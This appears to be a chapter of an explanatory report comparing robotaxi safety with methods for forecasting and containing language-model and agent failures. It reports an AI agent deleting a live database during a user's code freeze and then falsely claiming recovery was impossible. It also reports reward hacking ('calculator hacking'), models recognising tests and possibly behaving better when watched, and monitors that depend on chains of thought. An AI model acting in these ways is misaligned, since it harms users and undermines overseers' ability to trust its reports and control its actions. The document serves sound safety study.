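Remote assistants also need enough time and authority to solve the problem. Waymo says its assistants give advice that the driving software can accept or reject. They respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. Only a US-based team that deals with crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The team could move it a short distance at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never done so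 outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla gives its staff more authority, allowing them to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Communication delay matters more when remote staff have more authority over the car. Markey's office found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, and cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo's typical delays are 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. That extra tenth of a second matters little to a stationary car waiting for a yes or no, compared with the minutes it may spend in a queue for an assistant.

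Finally, the system has to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but in the school-bus incident of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car drove on after an assistant wrongly answered "No". The assurance is hard to keep because a car asks for help when its software is unsure, and unsure software can't easily judge when to overrule the reply. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

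Markey's office especially criticises Waymo for using remote assistants in the Philippines. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not a US one. This may be a weakness, although the assistant who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan.

Koopman overstates the idea when he says that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a very real sense, a failure of one of these four requirements. Remote assistance can deal with situations that stay the same for a while, but in the Cruise crash the woman was in the robotaxi's lane for less than a second before the impact, too little time for any request for help to be answered.

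One way to contain errors is to put high-stakes questions to two assistants and let the car go only if both agree. If each assistant is wrong once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. The extra work would probably be manageable for stopped school buses, but checking every dark signal this way in a blackout would raise the minimum in the queue example from 50 assistants to 100.

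## Predicting a language model's unseen failures before release

The agent tests by Jia and colleagues measured how often models misbehave in invented situations, but nobody knows how often those situations occur in real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations people had with an older model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. This resembles the silent testing of cars, in which new software receives real sensor data but cannot steer.

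### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying details. It keeps the conversation up to each chosen message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply, which no user receives.
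3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix a grading prompt for each kind. A language model then grades the replies, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

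Suppose someone asked the old model for a week of vegetarian dinners, received a plan, and then asked for a Tuesday meal without nuts. The simulation keeps these messages and has the new model write the revised Tuesday dinner, so the new model works from the old model's plan rather than its own. The simulation stops after one reply because longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

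Because the conversations come from real use, the failure rate can be estimated without the reweighting used in importance sampling, but rare failures will hardly ever appear in them.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or emotional harm, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only a filtered subset of ordinary chats.

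Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the researchers worked retrospectively on the earlier models. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but the day before they looked at the outcomes.

### Mixed results

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

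| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

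The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat simply assuming that rates would not change on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and a large gain on lying about tools nearly offset a large loss on fabricated facts.

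Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered. Its forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9. Their defence is fair, but an assumption of no change is bound to do well when rates change little and badly when they change a lot. A developer reading the forecasts before release doesn't yet know which behaviours will change.

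The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, whose rate it underestimated by a factor of 21. It predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. A faithful simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any difference must come from the simulation and not from the use of another model's conversations. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the errors arose because it generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem it says it has since corrected. If so, this is good news, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The correction still needs to be tested on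 a later release before anyone relies on it.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had carried out a search. If a user asked how to split a restaurant bill, for example, the model might enter the sum in the browser and present this as looking something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Each case does little harm, but it misleads the user about where the answer came from.

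The calculator hacking episode illustrates how old conversations can reveal a new fault. The earlier conversations only had to contain questions that prompted the new model to use the trick, which appeared in none of them. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed calculator hacking before release.

However, the researchers ran this audit afterwards, when everyone knew there was something to find. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and it was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. The audit has therefore caught one new fault out of one, which at the 95% confidence level is consistent with a catch rate as low as one in 20.

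For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A fault that occurred once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assumed that the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times, which is the weak point of the argument. If the audit cannot detect some kind of fault, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will wrongly appear complete.

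### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs as well as on the conversation. These resources may have changed or disappeared since the original session. Running an unreleased agent on live systems would be worse, since it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file, this simulator writes what the file would contain. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

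The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Once the simulator had all four, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might spot flaws that this one missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42.6% for a later simulation of GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

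### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so tests need to be realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the samples in each group of traditional tests. The clues in the traditional tests were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

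A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it replies. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In the traditional tests, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

The results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, which suggests that newer models may be harder to fool. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but several models had produced those sessions, so this isn't a clean comparison. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release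 by Simulating Deployment* says a model can become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last looked at it. Both also happen in real work, so making every simulated tool run smoothly wouldn't solve the problem.

Astra behaved better than Sol in this simulation, and suspicion of being tested does not seem to explain the difference. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra's count was 53% lower, and the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This check would miss any suspicion that a model did not write down.

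Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra in six purpose-built scenarios. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### What old conversations leave out

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

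1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the developer would see a clean run. By the rule of three, that run shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. If the released model then handled 50 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about five times daily. A 95% chance of seeing it in advance would require 30 million simulated conversations.

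OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate its experiments can practically measure at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the resulting bias, as importance sampling does for traffic.

Simulating more conversations will not help predict failures that depend on new abilities. People ask a model for what they think it can do, so conversations with a model that can work for only a few minutes contain few requests that would take days. Driving records from cities without snow similarly lack examples of driving in snow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed, and later restored limited access.

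An experiment with older conversations gives some idea of how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether researchers outside the company could use the method without its private data. They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these conversations at about the same rate as in real use, even though they predate the model by more than a year.

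Accuracy fell only moderately overall, with an average error across the tracked behaviours of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of the sample consisted only of a greeting. Old chats can therefore still help predict how a new model will chat, but they are poor evidence about work that people had barely begun to give to models when the chats took place.

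### Extrapolating from very small chances

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a good reply 999 times and a bad one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published in February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured the chance of a bad reply for each test query and used the highest values to forecast failures across far more queries. Their method uses more information than the rule of three, which makes no distinction among queries that have not yet failed.

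Take a harmless fault, answering an English question in French. For each query, researchers estimate the probability p of a French reply, by sampling many replies or, for one exact wording, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive pieces. They then convert p to a score,

s = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, describes how the largest of many random values behave. Jones and colleagues assumed that these scores follow one of its standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution. Far out in the tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above s is then a straight line:

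log(fraction above s) = as + b,

where a is negative. They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The fraction above Q is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper has a minus sign before b in this last step. This appears to be an error, because the formulas in its appendix give a plus sign. The forecast probability is then p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

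Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a French reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, and the line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) = −0.72,

which corresponds to a probability of about 13%.

| Number of queries | Score Q | Chance of a French reply to the worst query |
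|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

A test with one reply to each of 1,000 queries would probably produce no French. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one query to get a French reply in about one of every eight attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme queries. If the one-in-1,000 query had a 2% chance instead of 1%, the line through the two points would give 29% for 100,000 queries. Fitting ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A developer may also need to consider the combined risk from queries that are each very unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a French reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

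Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were far larger, although the probabilities were generally tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

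Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query's chance of failure 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method did so 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies instead of calculating the probability of one exact wording, and the typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging because full replies are closer to what users receive.

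Nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds at the scale of real deployment. The "deployment" in these experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, but real users change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

### Finding failures through users' reactions

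Jones and colleagues' method also requires a precise definition of the behaviour before measurement can start, and few people would have thought to define calculator hacking. In January 2026, OpenAI described a search that needs no such definition (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). AI judges read past conversations and picked out those in which the user's mood worsened. They then assessed whether the assistant had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the faults by theme.

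In one conversation, the assistant ended almost every message by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. It did this eight times in a row, until the user told it to stop. No single message was a problem, so a grader checking them one at a time might have passed them all. In another conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. The macro deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained. Deployment simulation could easily miss such a case because it stops at the assistant's reply, so the user never runs the code.

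Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The judge models also detected known differences between models without being told of them, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. As a judge, the more capable GPT-5 found more real problems than the older o3 and o1 and rated the problems' severity more accurately.

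Even if violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, a search limited to those conversations can miss most violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 would have both a worsening mood and a violation, while 950 would have a violation without a worsening mood. The search would cover fewer than one in ten violations.

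It is weakest when the user is content or doesn't know that anything went wrong. Someone may thank the assistant for flattering but bad advice, and a hospital employee may thank an agent that has just merged the records of twins. Harm to other people can also go unnoticed. In a case that Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined it only because the message sounded distressed, which they took as a sign of the user's mood, so they might have missed a cheerful request for the same help.

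This search also begins only after people have used the model, so it cannot protect the first person who encounters a failure. A small initial release would expose fewer people to failures, but it would also produce fewer reactions to search.

### What someone has to name in advance

Tests like those of Jia and colleagues require people to name both a type of risk and a situation in which it might arise. Each of the three methods removes at least part of that requirement, but they differ in how much their users must already know.

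| Method | Must someone name the behaviour? | Where the situations come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-behaviour forecasting | Yes | A chosen source of test queries | Any behaviour nobody has defined |
| Deployment simulation | For a forecast, yes; for the audit, no | Conversations with earlier models | Very rare failures, and those that need new abilities |
| Search through users' reactions | No | Whatever people do after release | Failures that users do not notice or mind |

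Forecasting rare behaviours helps with known hazards whose frequency is uncertain. It can warn a developer about a failure that has never occurred in testing, but only if someone has already thought of it. With deployment simulation, developers do not have to invent situations, which is a large advantage for a chatbot because no team could write down everything that millions of people ask. Its audit can also find behaviour that nobody has named, although the evidence for this is a single case. Only the search through reactions needs neither a named behaviour nor a prepared situation, but it finds a failure only after it has reached a user.

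The methods work better together. For example, once the judges had found the assistant's habit of asking permission, OpenAI could write a grading prompt for it and use deployment simulation to forecast how often the next model would ask. If the habit then became too rare to appear in a simulation, researchers could measure its small probability on each query and extrapolate.

All three still depend on a program that can detect bad replies. For several kinds of dishonesty, Williams and colleagues' graders rely on the model's chain of thought, for instance to find evidence that the model made a claim it had identified as false. If later models' chains of thought show less of their reasoning, the measured rates of dishonesty could fall while the true rates stayed the same. The check after release would not reveal this, because it uses the same graders.

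## The Replit database deletion and safe stopping for software agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app it was helping Jason Lemkin build, then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Replit's customers build apps by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding.

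Lemkin gives the fullest account in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work on the app. The agent ran destructive database commands even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

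The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, because Replit's software had no way to enforce one. Lemkin also had not realised that the app used a single database for both experiments and live data. The agent could therefore delete the data even though it had been told to leave them alone.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering "any database changes".

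Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, and gave the agent access to the company's recovery documentation. Masad also promised a planning mode in which the agent can chat but not change anything. Lemkin welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

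### What rests on the agent's word

Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own description of the event, including the statement that it had "panicked". The evidence for the story varies considerably from one part to another.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin, with screenshots; Masad acknowledged the complaint |
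| The data came back | Lemkin |
| The deletion covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | The agent; Lemkin later repeated the figures |
| The agent "panicked" when database queries returned nothing | The agent |
| The agent destroyed "months of work" | The agent, nine days into the project |

When a language model explains its earlier behaviour, it writes new text that may not match what caused the behaviour. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published when GPT-4 was its leading model, warn that asking an agent to justify itself afterwards will probably produce a made-up account. The empty queries can at least be checked in a log of the agent's commands. Masad promised a postmortem to determine what had happened, according to NDTV, so the company was not treating the agent's confession as the explanation.

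The agent's false statement about recovery is also ambiguous. Lemkin calls it deception, but he also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so it may have been a confident guess rather than a lie. Either way, Lemkin nearly lost the data because of it. He later said in an interview for Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim.

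### What pulling over would have meant

A software agent has reached the equivalent of a robotaxi's minimal risk condition when the data are consistent, the app still works, and a person knows what the agent has and hasn't done.

Before the deletion, the Replit agent could already stop safely. If it did get empty results from the database, it could have stopped and reported them. It was not partway through anything, and the freeze meant that no change was urgent. An agent that pauses before its first command usually doesn't obstruct anyone, unlike a car that stops in a traffic lane.

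After the deletion, the safest course for the agent was to run no further commands, list the ones it had already run, and report that it had not confirmed whether a backup existed. Further changes could have made recovery harder.

### A migration that stops halfway

Pausing is much riskier in the middle of a task. Suppose an online shop stores its prices in dollars and asks an agent to convert them to cents. The agent has to multiply 100,000 prices by 100 and then switch the app to a version that expects cents. It notices something odd after converting 60,000 prices and stops.

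| Version of the app | A $25 item the agent has converted | A $25 item it has not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Old, expects dollars | Sells for $2,500 | Sells for $25 |
| New, expects cents | Sells for $25 | Sells for 25 cents |

Neither version charges the right price for every item. Either finishing the job or undoing it would have left a working shop. Starting again from the beginning would multiply the first 60,000 prices twice. You can't tell from the prices where the agent stopped, because 2,500 could be the price of a $25 lamp it has converted or a $2,500 sofa it hasn't.

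One remedy is a transaction, in which the database treats a group of changes as provisional until the program commits them. If the agent stops early, the database discards all 60,000 changes.

The agent can also do the work in a safer order. It adds a second column for cents, fills it, checks it, switches the app to the new column, and deletes the old column last. Stopping before that final step does little harm because the original prices are still there. Until then, the app must write every price change to both columns, or they will stop matching.

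Neither remedy helps with actions outside the database. Shavit and colleagues consider an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and has to stop after sending two invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script to tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. This becomes difficult as tasks get longer, because the fallback has to change after every step. They add that a graceful exit from a complicated task might need a second agent to carry it out.

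### Seven fallbacks and their gaps

Software developers have many more ways to undo or contain a mistake than carmakers do. Each fails in different circumstances.

| Fallback | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Shows what a command would change | The live data differ from the trial data |
| Transaction | Makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all | The program has already committed the changes, or they lie outside the database |
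| Backup | Restores an earlier state | Anything saved since the backup is lost |
| Compensating action | Offsets an action with another, such as a refund | The first action has already had consequences |
| Separate test environment | Keeps experiments away from live data | Someone eventually moves the results across |
| Narrow permissions | Make some actions impossible | The task needs the dangerous permission |
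| Asking a person | Brings in knowledge the agent lacks | The person is absent, rushed or misinformed |

A transaction alone would probably not have saved Lemkin's data, because a database checks that a set of commands ran completely, and a complete deletion passes that check. Separate databases would have helped, because the agent's commands would then have reached only test data.

Replit now combines several of these measures. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by adding or removing columns. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of the live system, and applies the changes once the user approves.

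This prevents the agent from deleting data the way it deleted Lemkin's, but a narrower risk remains. If the agent renames a column, the publishing tool prompts the user to confirm that it is a rename, and drops the column's data without that confirmation. A hurried click by the user could therefore still destroy live records, even if the agent's edit was sensible.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects it, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. This is a reasonable default, since few shops would want to lose a morning's orders when they undo a change to the home page. But if someone rolled back only the code after the price migration, the old app would read cents as dollars.

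Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to do it. This gap in permissions matters more as agents become more capable. They recommend limiting agents to monitored channels, though they doubt that existing restrictions can contain highly capable agents.

### Actions nobody can take back

The value of all these fallbacks depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups. Its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists making payments, sending messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Actions through other companies' services fall in between because they can be undone only under certain conditions.

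The Replit case complicates this list because Lemkin's deleted data was recovered. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the systems around it and often on time. For example, Replit can recover a live database only for seven days after a user removes it. A mistaken payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates. A confidential message sent to the wrong person is harder to undo, because no follow-up can make the recipient forget it.

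Developers can often make an action reversible with little effort. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a file system can move deleted files to a bin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a user can reverse a whole group at once. These measures give people time to notice an error, but they do not help if nobody notices it before that time runs out.

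### When an agent should ask

Suppose a wrong action would cost L, a question to the user costs c in time and annoyance, and the agent is right with probability p. If it acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the user always answers correctly, asking costs only c. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c,

or, rearranged, when p < 1 − c/L.

With L = $10,000 and c = $1, the agent should act alone only if p is above 0.9999. If a mistake costs $10, the threshold falls to 0.9.

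The ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro in the last section is a good case for this rule. According to Sheahan, the user reported losing all their data when the macro deleted whole rows, and the AI judge faulted the assistant for neither asking for clarification nor providing a way to recover the data.

Suppose the assistant was 80% sure that the user meant whole rows, and that rebuilding lost data would cost $500. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $500 = $100, so a question that costs $1 is worth asking. If the macro first copies the sheet, a wrong guess costs only $2 of the user's time. The expected loss falls to 40 cents, which is less than the cost of the question, so the assistant can go ahead without asking. Making an action reversible is often better than asking about it, because it also protects the user when the assistant is confident but wrong.

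The Replit agent didn't need this calculation. Lemkin had already told it to ask, whatever its confidence.

### Why overconfidence defeats the rule

The rule depends on p, and an agent's estimate of p is least reliable when it matters most. Suppose an agent estimates that it has a 99.999% chance of being right, and a mistake would cost $10,000. It calculates an expected loss of 10 cents and acts. If agents like it are right only 95% of the time in unfamiliar situations, the expected loss is $500.

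Good average performance can hide this. An agent might take 100,000 actions with these stakes, of which 100 are unfamiliar. If it gets five of the unfamiliar ones wrong and everything else right, its overall accuracy is 0.99995, which is above the 0.9999 threshold. A developer who applied the rule to the average would let it act alone every time, including on the unfamiliar actions, where it is wrong 5% of the time.

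The third policy in the table uses the detector from the earlier section on unfamiliar situations. The detector catches 95% of unfamiliar cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones.

| Policy | Questions | Cost of questions | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Always ask | 100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Ask when the detector raises an alarm | 5,090 | $5,090 | $2,500 | $7,590 |

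Only 95 of the 5,090 questions concern unfamiliar cases, yet asking all 5,090 does far less harm than the other policies. A software agent can raise many more false alarms than a car can, because a needless question does much less harm than a needless stop in traffic.

This advantage disappears if the user stops reading the questions. Let e be the chance that the user approves a wrong action. Asking then prevents only a fraction 1 − e of the losses, and the rule becomes

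(1 − p)(1 − e)L > c.

When e reaches 1, no question is worth asking. The table treats e as zero, but e probably rises with the number of questions.

Developers would also struggle to verify a probability as high as 0.9999. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 comparable cases without an error, and an unfamiliar situation has few comparable cases. For the most damaging actions, requiring approval every time is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

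### How people and agents behave in practice

If an agent takes 500 actions in a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than four hours approving them. Shavit and colleagues noted early on that people with many decisions to approve will hurry through each one, and that an agent that asks too often is tiresome to use.

Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness in submissions to the US government that Casper and Mindermann cite. Users get used to the prompts and approve without looking. Casper and Mindermann also cite Anthropic's 2026 measurements of agents in real use, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. The agents checked in more as tasks became more complex.

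This suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works if the agent's mistakes develop slowly, but it is little help against a database command that finishes in seconds. Such commands need a check before they run.

There is less direct evidence about how agents behave when they have a reason to stop. The tests by Jia and colleagues measured how agents respond to a user who pushes them to cut corners. Agents may respond quite differently to an instruction that can be read two ways in good faith, such as the request for the macro. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work with GPT-6 Astra, about one session in 1,600 involved serious misbehaviour. Neither result shows how often agents go back and repair their mistakes.

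### Recommendations and the evidence for them

Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of a July 2026 report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, several of them about fallback. An agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions through controls it cannot tamper with. Monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on what the agent reports about itself, as the false claim about Lemkin's rollback illustrates.

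The companion report cites a Singaporean government framework with four triggers for human review: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Lemkin's freeze was a user-set limit. Developers can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, which is sensible for routine work, but the example of the 100,000 actions shows that a good record on familiar tasks can be misleading.

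Partnership on AI recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person while the agent is working. The monitoring should be stricter when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse, or the agent can choose its own tools and remember things between sessions. The organization acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its users or miss critical failures.

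Most of these recommendations rest on sound engineering experience, but few have been through anything like a controlled test.

| Recommendation | Main support so far |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Several developers use them, and Replit added them after the deletion |
| Stop controls that the agent cannot change | Developers and governments agree on them |
| Rollback | It recovered Lemkin's data, in a single case |
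| Human approval | Data from real use, which also show fatigue |
| Real-time failure detection | Experience in other safety-critical industries |

Agreement among companies shows that a measure is practical, but not how many accidents it prevents. Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory and prioritize research on which practices hold up in real use. A developer could start by giving agents copies of real systems, planting ambiguous requests and half-finished migrations, and counting how often the agents ask, stop at a safe point or restore the original state. Running the same tasks with and without each safeguard would show how much damage it prevents.

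The companion report also deals mainly with known kinds of risk and leaves how to find new ones as an open problem. Some of its measures can still limit the harm from unforeseen risks. A rollback restores a database whether the damage came from an agent's error, a misunderstood instruction or something nobody has thought of, provided somebody notices the damage and knows the rollback exists.

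## Which driving-safety methods carry over to open-ended agents

Many of the safety methods engineers use for driverless cars also work for a software agent with a narrow job. A shop whose agent can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 can list the agent's possible actions, test it on last month's requests and switch it off between customers. An agent with a command line and an instruction such as "keep our website running over the weekend" is much less like a car. The table compares a robotaxi with this kind of open-ended agent.

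| Question | Robotaxi | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can people bound the task? | Yes, to driving within an ODD | Only by making the agent less general |
| How many actions are possible? | Few controls, and similar commands have similar effects | Almost anything that software can do |
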